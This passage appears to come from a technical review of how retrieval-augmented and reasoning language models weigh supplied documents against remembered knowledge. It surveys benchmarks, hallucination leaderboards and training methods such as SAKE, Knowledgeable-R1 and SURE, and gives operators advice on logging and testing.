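| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 48.8% | 43.6% | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| ReSearch (base) | 39.6% | 40.6% | 70.7% | 58.6% |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 42.4% | 25.5% | 16.0% |

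The two versions of Search-R1 were almost equally accurate, but the version with an extra reward for correctly formatted output was far less faithful to its search results. An operator who looked only at accuracy would not notice the difference in faithfulness.

A model can score low without answering from memory. The version with the format reward often searched again without discussing the results it had just found. Silently discarding a useless passage, which is sensible, could also lower a model's score. Identifying memory use would have required testing the same questions without search.

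Training Search-R1 with a small extra reward for using the search results raised its faithfulness from 60.8% to 69.7% and its exact answers from 43.1% to 44.7% across seven datasets. The gain in faithfulness may be overstated because the same automatic judge supplied the reward and scored the outcome. At least in this case, closer use of the documents did not reduce accuracy.

### Summaries of a relevant document

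Summarization tests a different skill from handling unhelpful retrieval. The model receives a relevant document and should summarize it without adding information. Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a well-known leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims.

Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* compared four reasoning models with related ordinary models on an early version of the leaderboard.

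| Ordinary and reasoning model | Summaries with unsupported claims: ordinary | Reasoning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 |

Two of the gaps are large, but the other two are under one point on a test of about 1,000 articles, so they could be due to chance.

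Vectara later replaced those articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, and told models not to use their internal knowledge. When it announced the change, it reported a hallucination rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for several other reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. These models also differ in size and training, so the ranking can't show that reasoning caused the gap.

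Vectara's published research suggests the opposite. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) scored 12 models on 511 tasks. They used a more accurate judge, which is given examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same source. The reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of unsupported or invalid responses, at 7.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, came fourth with 12.5%, ahead of GPT-4o with 15.9%. On the 139 tasks that involved answering questions about supplied passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed once, GPT-4o seven times and o3-mini nine times.

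The choice of judge may explain part of the conflict. On a set of difficult summaries, an open version of the leaderboard's detector had a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, against 50% for guessing. The newer judge reached 84.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector, because the researchers picked the summarized articles partly for disagreements between detectors, including that one.

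Neither score measures memory use well. Human reviewers had labeled some additions "benign", meaning absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. These additions are the closest thing in the data to correct answers from memory. Tamber and colleagues' judge rated 50 of the 84 summaries in this group fully supported, so a model could add many remembered facts with little effect on its ranking.

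### Turning reasoning and retrieval on separately

In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) tested three models with reasoning and retrieval each switched on and off. The models wrote structured clinical notes from 326 clinician-patient conversations, many of them synthetic, and Faisal prompted them to use only information stated in the conversation. Each score below is the average of seven measures of similarity to a reference note, and higher scores are better.

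| Model | Neither | Reasoning only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 | 0.527 | 0.484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.506 |

Reasoning clearly made GPT-5.4's notes worse and had little effect on the other two models. Without retrieval, reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's rating from 4.10 to 3.28 out of 5 with one AI judge and from 4.70 to 3.62 with the other. The size of the drop is less certain, because the average gives equal weight to three datasets and one has only ten conversations. GPT-5.4's similarity score fell by 0.088 on that dataset and by 0.033 on the largest, which has 250 conversations.

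In this experiment, the retrieved item was another conversation with its finished note, which the model was supposed to use only as an example of style. All the evidence was in the conversation the model was writing a note for, so the experiment does not measure memory fallback. The lower scores could reflect omissions, poor structure or invented details, and Faisal does not break them down. Reasoning can harm a task that requires close attention to supplied text, and operators have to measure the effect for each model.

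### What an operator should log and test

To let someone check later whether the model used its documents, the system should log for each query:

- the question, every search the system ran and the number of rounds
- the passages it returned, with their scores and document versions
- the full prompt, the model version and the thinking setting
- the reply, any sources it cited and whether it declined to answer

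Reviewers can then check a random sample to see whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. This gives the operator a measured figure to replace the 200 in 1,000 from the earlier example. The log should keep the passages, since a citation shows only that the system attached a source.

To measure fallback, the operator can make a test copy of the collection and remove the documents that answer a chosen set of questions. The retailer in the earlier example could remove its returns policy, confirm that no other page gives the withdrawal period, and ask the shopper's question three ways:

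1. With no documents, and with permission to use memory, to see whether the model knows an answer.
2. With the test copy, under the normal instructions, to see whether the model uses that knowledge, declines or invents something.
3. With the full collection, to check that the model has not become too cautious to answer when the policy is available.

The test questions should include both public facts and facts that only the company knows, with results reported separately. Eighteen questions can reveal a system that almost never declines to answer, but they are too few to compare two careful systems. The margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions and about 5 with 400.

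The results should list right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and show how many of the right answers had no support in the documents. The operator can then weigh errors by their consequences. A new model, thinking setting or search limit can affect any of these numbers, so the operator should test again after each change.

Some test questions should also come late in a conversation. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions, so a system that correctly declines to answer at the start of a conversation may not do so later.

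## Prompts and training that change which source the model uses

Developers can change which source a model relies on by rewording the prompt, rearranging the input or training the model further. Some methods aim to make the model use its documents more, some to make it rely on accurate internal knowledge when a document is bad, and some to make it abstain more often. These aims can conflict, since a model that learns to ignore a false page about the EU withdrawal period might also ignore a correct page about a change in the law. Similarly, training a model to abstain when information is missing from its documents might make it abstain before trying to recall that information.

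### Telling the model to use only the documents

Tao and colleagues, who devised the CoPE score for how much of a reply the supplied text supports, tested whether better instructions could raise it. They compared their original prompt, which did not mention outside information, with three instructions:

- The strict prompt told the model to use only the supplied text and add nothing.
- The balanced prompt told it to draw evenly on every part of the text, including details that seemed less relevant.
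- The combined prompt gave both instructions.

They also tried a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked the model to work through the text step by step before answering. The table shows the contextual-knowledge (CK) scores of Llama 3.2 90B, an ordinary model, when given 50 sentences of text.

| Prompt | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Strict | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
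| Balanced | 61.5 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Combined | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| Chain of thought | 73.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Chain of thought and combined | 75.1 | 78.3 | 76.9 |

The ban on outside information produced most of the gain. Asking for even coverage without that ban lowered the score in English and Danish. The paper gives the last two rows the same label, but their order suggests that the first is chain of thought alone. If so, adding the combined instruction to chain of thought gained only 2 to 4 points, not the 10 to 15 claimed in the text.

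The CK score could rise with chain of thought even as the model covered less of the text, because Tao and colleagues measure coverage separately, for each part of the text:

$$\mathrm{CR}_q = \frac{m_q}{|Q_q|}$$

where |*Q<sub>q</sub>*| is the number of sentences in part *q* and *m<sub>q</sub>* the number of statements in the reply that this part supports. The CK score divides by the length of the reply, while this recall score divides by the length of the source, so a short reply can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose a reply makes 40 statements and a 50-sentence text supports 28 of them, each from a different sentence. Its CK score is 70 and it covers 56% of the text. A reply with 12 statements, 9 of them supported, has a CK score of 75 but covers only 18%.

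Llama's English answers were about a quarter to a third as long with chain of thought as without it. Tao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning used up much of the token limit and made the model more likely to go beyond the text.

The combined instruction also raised Llama's CK score on summaries, from 83.2 to 90.5 for meeting transcripts and from 77.4 to 83.1 for collections of tweets. The summaries were about as close to human-written ones as before on two standard measures of similarity, and closer on a third, which is based on entailment. An AI judge rated the meeting summaries slightly less relevant and the tweet summaries more relevant.

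All these tests used relevant text. When the documents don't help, telling the model to add nothing to them should make it answer from memory less often, which suits the retailer's assistant but not a general one. The instruction also leaves the model with no defence against a false page, as Jeripity Venkata's experiment showed.

### Filtering and ordering the passages

A system can also remove useless passages before the model answers. Chen and colleagues built LiR³AG to do this after they found that Qwen3 tended to turn to its own knowledge, often at length, when passages were irrelevant. The method gives a model with thinking turned off a ready-made chain of evidence:

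1. A retriever returns the top passages, normally five.
2. An ordinary model, GPT-4o-mini, discards the passages that do not bear on the question and puts the rest in the order in which the argument needs them.
3. GPT-4o-mini arranges them as numbered reasoning steps.
4. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, answers from those steps.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions that require several linked facts.

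| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiHop-RAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, ordinary RAG | 31.0 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on, ordinary RAG | 32.8 | 56.2 | 59.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on, ordinary RAG | 38.0 | 57.9 | 64.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, LiR³AG | 40.2 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 32.6 |

LiR³AG beat a reasoning model four times its size on every dataset. Chen and colleagues also report that it used 98% fewer output tokens and 58.6% less inference time than reasoning models.

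However, the win over the larger model depends on having GPT-4o-mini prepare the passages. When Qwen3-8B prepared them itself, the Musique score fell to 23.4%, about the same as its score with thinking simply turned on. GPT-4o-mini may also have added its own knowledge. Without the retriever, the system still scored 17.8% on Musique, while Qwen3-8B alone, with thinking off and no documents, scored 3.8%.

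Chen and colleagues did not measure what the system does when the filter rejects every passage. Qwen3-8B might then answer from its internal knowledge or abstain. The filter could also discard a correct page because the page contradicts GPT-4o-mini's internal knowledge, and average accuracy would not show how often that happens.

### Placing the evidence before and after the reasoning

Some systems search in the middle of the model's reasoning, so the documents arrive after the model has already written a lot of text. In *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether that text makes the documents harder to use. They varied how much three reasoning models wrote before a single search and always supplied every document needed for the answer. The models' answers were less accurate the more they had written before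 the search.

The researchers attribute this to attention. As a model processes a new document, it also attends to its earlier reasoning, which can distort its reading. They measured the interference as

$$\mathcal{I}(d,r) = \frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{i \in d} \log \frac{\sum_{j \in r} A_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in d} A_{ij}}$$

where *d* is the document, *r* the earlier reasoning and *A<sub>ij</sub>* the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*. Interference rose with the length of the reasoning in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Some of that rise is automatic, because a longer trace contains more tokens to attend to, so the measure alone doesn't show that attention caused the errors.

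Their remedy, SAKE, needs no training. It places each document in the input twice, once at the start and once after the reasoning that led to the search:

$$[\,I;\; d_t, \ldots, d_1;\; q;\; r_1, d_1, \ldots, r_t, d_t\,]$$

Here *I* is the instruction, *q* is the question, and *r<sub>t</sub>* and *d<sub>t</sub>* are the reasoning and documents from search *t*. These models attend only to earlier text, so the reasoning cannot affect how they process the first copy, at the start. The second copy connects the document to the current step.

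The table shows how different arrangements affect Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on Musique questions that need two, three or four facts.

| Arrangement | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents after the reasoning | 25.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Two copies, both after the reasoning | 26.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| One copy, at the start | 31.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
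| SAKE | 35.2 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary RAG: one search before any reasoning | 32.0 | 22.0 | 15.8 |

Repetition alone did little, so the position of the first copy matters. But ordinary RAG scored higher than SAKE on the questions that needed three or four facts. It also scored higher in 7 of the 27 combinations of model and question type that Yu and colleagues tested. Their largest reported gain, 37.6 points, is over a search system that scored 39.4. Ordinary RAG scored 67.3 on the same questions, and SAKE beat it by 9.7 points.

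SAKE raised the three models' average accuracy by 5.8 to 8.8 points over the search system on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require web searches. But it lengthens the input after every search. It also puts each new document near the front, so the model must process most of the input again.

Yu and colleagues did not compare the wrong answers with the answers the models gave without documents, which could have shown whether the wrong answers came from memory. They also did not test whether SAKE gives useless documents more influence, a risk of any method that makes retrieved text more prominent.

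### Rewarding the model for finding the useful text

When training rewards only correct answers, a model that relies on a useless passage and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that found the evidence. *Lost in the Noise* adds a rationale-aware reward, RARE, which the model receives for identifying helpful information in its reasoning.

They built each training example from a question and an answer, adding a useful hint, distracting text, both, or neither. They compared four remedies on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table shows average scores across NoisyBench's three retrieval datasets.

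| Method | Qwen3-4B, random documents | Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.2 | 26.5 | 49.4 |
| Prompting | 58.9 | 27.7 | 48.4 |
| Supervised tuning | 34.2 | 18.4 | 41.7 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 53.4 | 27.4 | 49.9 |
| Reward for the outcome and the rationale | 57.7 | 29.7 | 51.0 |

Supervised tuning, which trained the models on example answers, hurt performance the most. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier skills. Training with the rationale reward gave better scores than training with the outcome-only reward in all three columns. But compared with the untrained models, it changed the retrieval scores by only −0.4, +3.2 and +1.5 points. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, it mainly prevented a loss that the outcome-only reward caused.

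The gain was larger on BBEH-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems. With random documents, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 20.3 to 33.4 with the rationale reward and fell to 15.9 with the outcome-only reward. The paper reports that the average over all 11 datasets with random documents rose by 55.4%, to 55.5. But the harmonic mean of the printed scores is 44.6, which makes the gain about 25%.

NoisyBench does not distinguish between questions the model could answer from memory and questions where it would need a document to correct its memory. The scores therefore can't show whether the reward changed how much the model relies on memory relative to documents.

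### Training a model to keep a correct memory

By contrast, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduced Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to keep its remembered answer when the documents are bad. The researchers applied it to four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. None was a reasoning model beforehand, but the training had them write out their reasoning before answering.

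For each training question, the model writes 16 answers without documents and 16 with them. An answer earns a reward if it matches the expected one exactly. The training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{J} = \lambda_{\mathrm{PK}} J_{\mathrm{PK}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{CK}} J_{\mathrm{CK}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{RPK}} J_{\mathrm{RPK}}$$

The first part improves answers without documents, and the second improves answers with them. The third takes the answers the model wrote without documents and adjusts how likely the model is to write the same text when the documents are present. Each part normally has a weight of 1.

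The third part compares each remembered answer with a pool *U*, which contains the rewards of all the answers to that question, with and without documents:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(U)}{\operatorname{std}(U)}, \qquad T(\hat{A}_i) = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i & \text{if } \hat{A}_i > 0 \\ \beta \hat{A}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, and *Â<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage, which tells the training to make the answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. The factor *β*, between 0.01 and 1, shrinks the penalty for a wrong memory. The update itself is

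$$J_{\mathrm{RPK}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \min\!\big[\rho_{i,t}\,T(\hat{A}_i),\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,T(\hat{A}_i)\big]$$

where *n* is the number of remembered answers and *ρ<sub>i,t</sub>* is the new probability of token *t* of answer *i*, given the question and documents, divided by the old one. Clipping this ratio limits how far one update can move the model.

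Suppose the shopper's question comes with a false page that says 21 days. The model answers correctly 12 times out of 16 without the page and 4 times out of 16 with it. Half of the 32 pooled answers are correct, so the correct answer recalled from memory, "14 days", has an advantage of +1, and the model learns to give it even when the page is present. A wrong answer from memory has an advantage of −1, which *β* can shrink to −0.01.

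Now suppose the law has changed and the page is right. All 16 remembered answers are wrong and all 16 answers based on the page are right. Training rewards using the page, but the penalty for repeating the outdated answer can again be as small as −0.01. On one dataset *β* fell to that minimum within eight training steps, so the method could plausibly make a model slower to accept corrections.

The researchers tested the models on a Chinese pharmacists' exam with irrelevant documents added. Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy rose from 62.2% to 67.6% after training. But on the questions it could already answer without documents, its accuracy went from 83.6% to 83.2%, a difference of about three questions. The whole gain came from questions it had previously got wrong, where accuracy rose from about 23% to 39%. The model had probably become better at the exam, since it had trained on other questions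 from it, but no better at keeping its correct answers when given irrelevant documents. Llama 3.1 8B did improve on the questions it could already answer, from 68.0% to 78.1%.

The same experiment also tested ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model practised only with documents. The prompt neither permitted nor forbade using memory. This training left Qwen's score on known questions almost unchanged, at 84.4%, and raised Llama's to 74.9%. The comparison is nearly matched, so it helps isolate how this kind of reasoning training affects the model's fallback on memory. However, the exam is multiple choice, so lucky guesses count, and practice on it may also have raised the scores.

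**Conflicting passages.** The effects were much larger here. The table shows accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning and after Knowledgeable-R1, with questions grouped by whether Qwen2.5-7B's memory and the document were right before training.

| Memory | Document | Multi-step questions: ordinary | Knowledgeable-R1 | Single-fact questions: ordinary | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
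| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% | 8.6% | 11.9% |

On multi-step questions, the method helped the model keep a correct memory far more often when the document was false, but made it 3.1 points worse at accepting a correct document when its memory was wrong. On single-fact questions, both effects were small, and the model became slightly better at accepting a correct document. When the input contained both true and false evidence, the method scored one point above ordinary reinforcement learning for Qwen and three points below it for Llama.

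On one multi-step question set, the trained Qwen model scored 43.9% with false passages and 36.7% with no passages. The false passages must have contained some useful clues, so not all of the model's correct answers with false passages came from memory.

Half of the documents in this training were false, a far higher share than a normal search would return. The researchers varied the share of false documents on one multi-step dataset.

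| False documents in training | Correct documents: ordinary | Knowledgeable-R1 | False documents: ordinary | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| 25% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

The researchers conclude that the method works even when false documents are rare, because it still came out ahead. But its advantage shrank from 17 points to 3, so most of the benefit came from practice on false documents. The training took about 24% longer than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also gave no credit for "I don't know", so it doesn't teach a model to abstain when both sources fail.

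### Rewarding the model for stopping when information is missing

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward to make reasoning models abstain more often, because the models tended to keep working on a problem after noticing that information was missing. People don't seem to do this. In an experiment with 83 participants, time spent on unanswerable questions did not differ reliably from time spent on answerable ones.

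The reward, called SURE, has two components. One depends on whether the model correctly answers or abstains. The other penalizes reasoning in the trace after the point where the model has worked out whether essential information is missing. If a question asks for a dog's medicine dose without giving the dog's weight, the model loses reward for going on to invent weights and calculate doses.

About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The models were already reasoning models, most with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and traces became 44% shorter. The models largely kept their ability to answer, unlike Trust-Align, the fine-tuned model that declined more than half of the answerable *DeclineCraft* questions. The test questions were new but came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the gains may be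 smaller on other kinds of question.

Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test retrieval. When a question depends on the weight of a stranger's dog and the text omits it, a model should stop as soon as it identifies the gap, because it cannot recall the weight. But if a retrieved page omits a withdrawal period, the model can probably recall it. A model trained to stop early might identify that the page covers only exchanges in shops and abstain before trying to recall the period. That would lower its fallback rate, but whether this is an improvement depends on whether the operator allows answers from memory.

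### Resisting bad documents and accepting good ones

A method that helps a model trust its memory over bad documents also needs to be tested on cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Of the methods here, only Knowledgeable-R1 reported results for those cases separately.

| Method | Aim | Reasoning model beforehand? | Tested on documents that correct a wrong memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
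| CoPE's prompts | More use of documents | No, for the scores above | No |
| LiR³AG | More use of documents | No, thinking was off | Not separately |
| SAKE | More use of documents | Yes | Not separately |
| Rationale-aware reward | More use of helpful text | Yes | Not separately |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | More use of sound memory | No | Yes: 3.1 points worse on one set, 1.0 better on another |
| SURE | More abstention | Yes | No |

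On the multi-step questions, Knowledgeable-R1 gained 33.1 points when the model's memory was right and the document wrong, and lost 3.1 when the memory was wrong and the document right. Considering only those two cases, the method improves the overall score if the first occurs more than about once for every eleven occurrences of the second. The first may be rarer than that for a retailer that uses RAG because its policies are newer than the model, since its documents will often be right where the model is wrong and will seldom be false. The 33-point gain also came from training in which half of the documents were false.

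Developers can adjust this balance. When the researchers doubled the weight on answers with documents, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with correct documents rose from 75.5% to 78.0% on one dataset, slightly above the 77.4% from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy with false documents fell from 37.3% to 32.7%, still well above the 19.7% from ordinary reinforcement learning. These averages include questions the model already knew, so they don't show whether it also became better at accepting corrections.

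Training for several situations at once can be difficult even when the examples cover all of them. *ReCon* (2026) deals with conflicts between documents and conflicts between documents and memory. Mixing both kinds in the training data was not enough, because the model learned unevenly from them during reinforcement learning. The method therefore rebalances the average size of the advantages from each kind. Neither kind covers unhelpful documents that contradict nothing.
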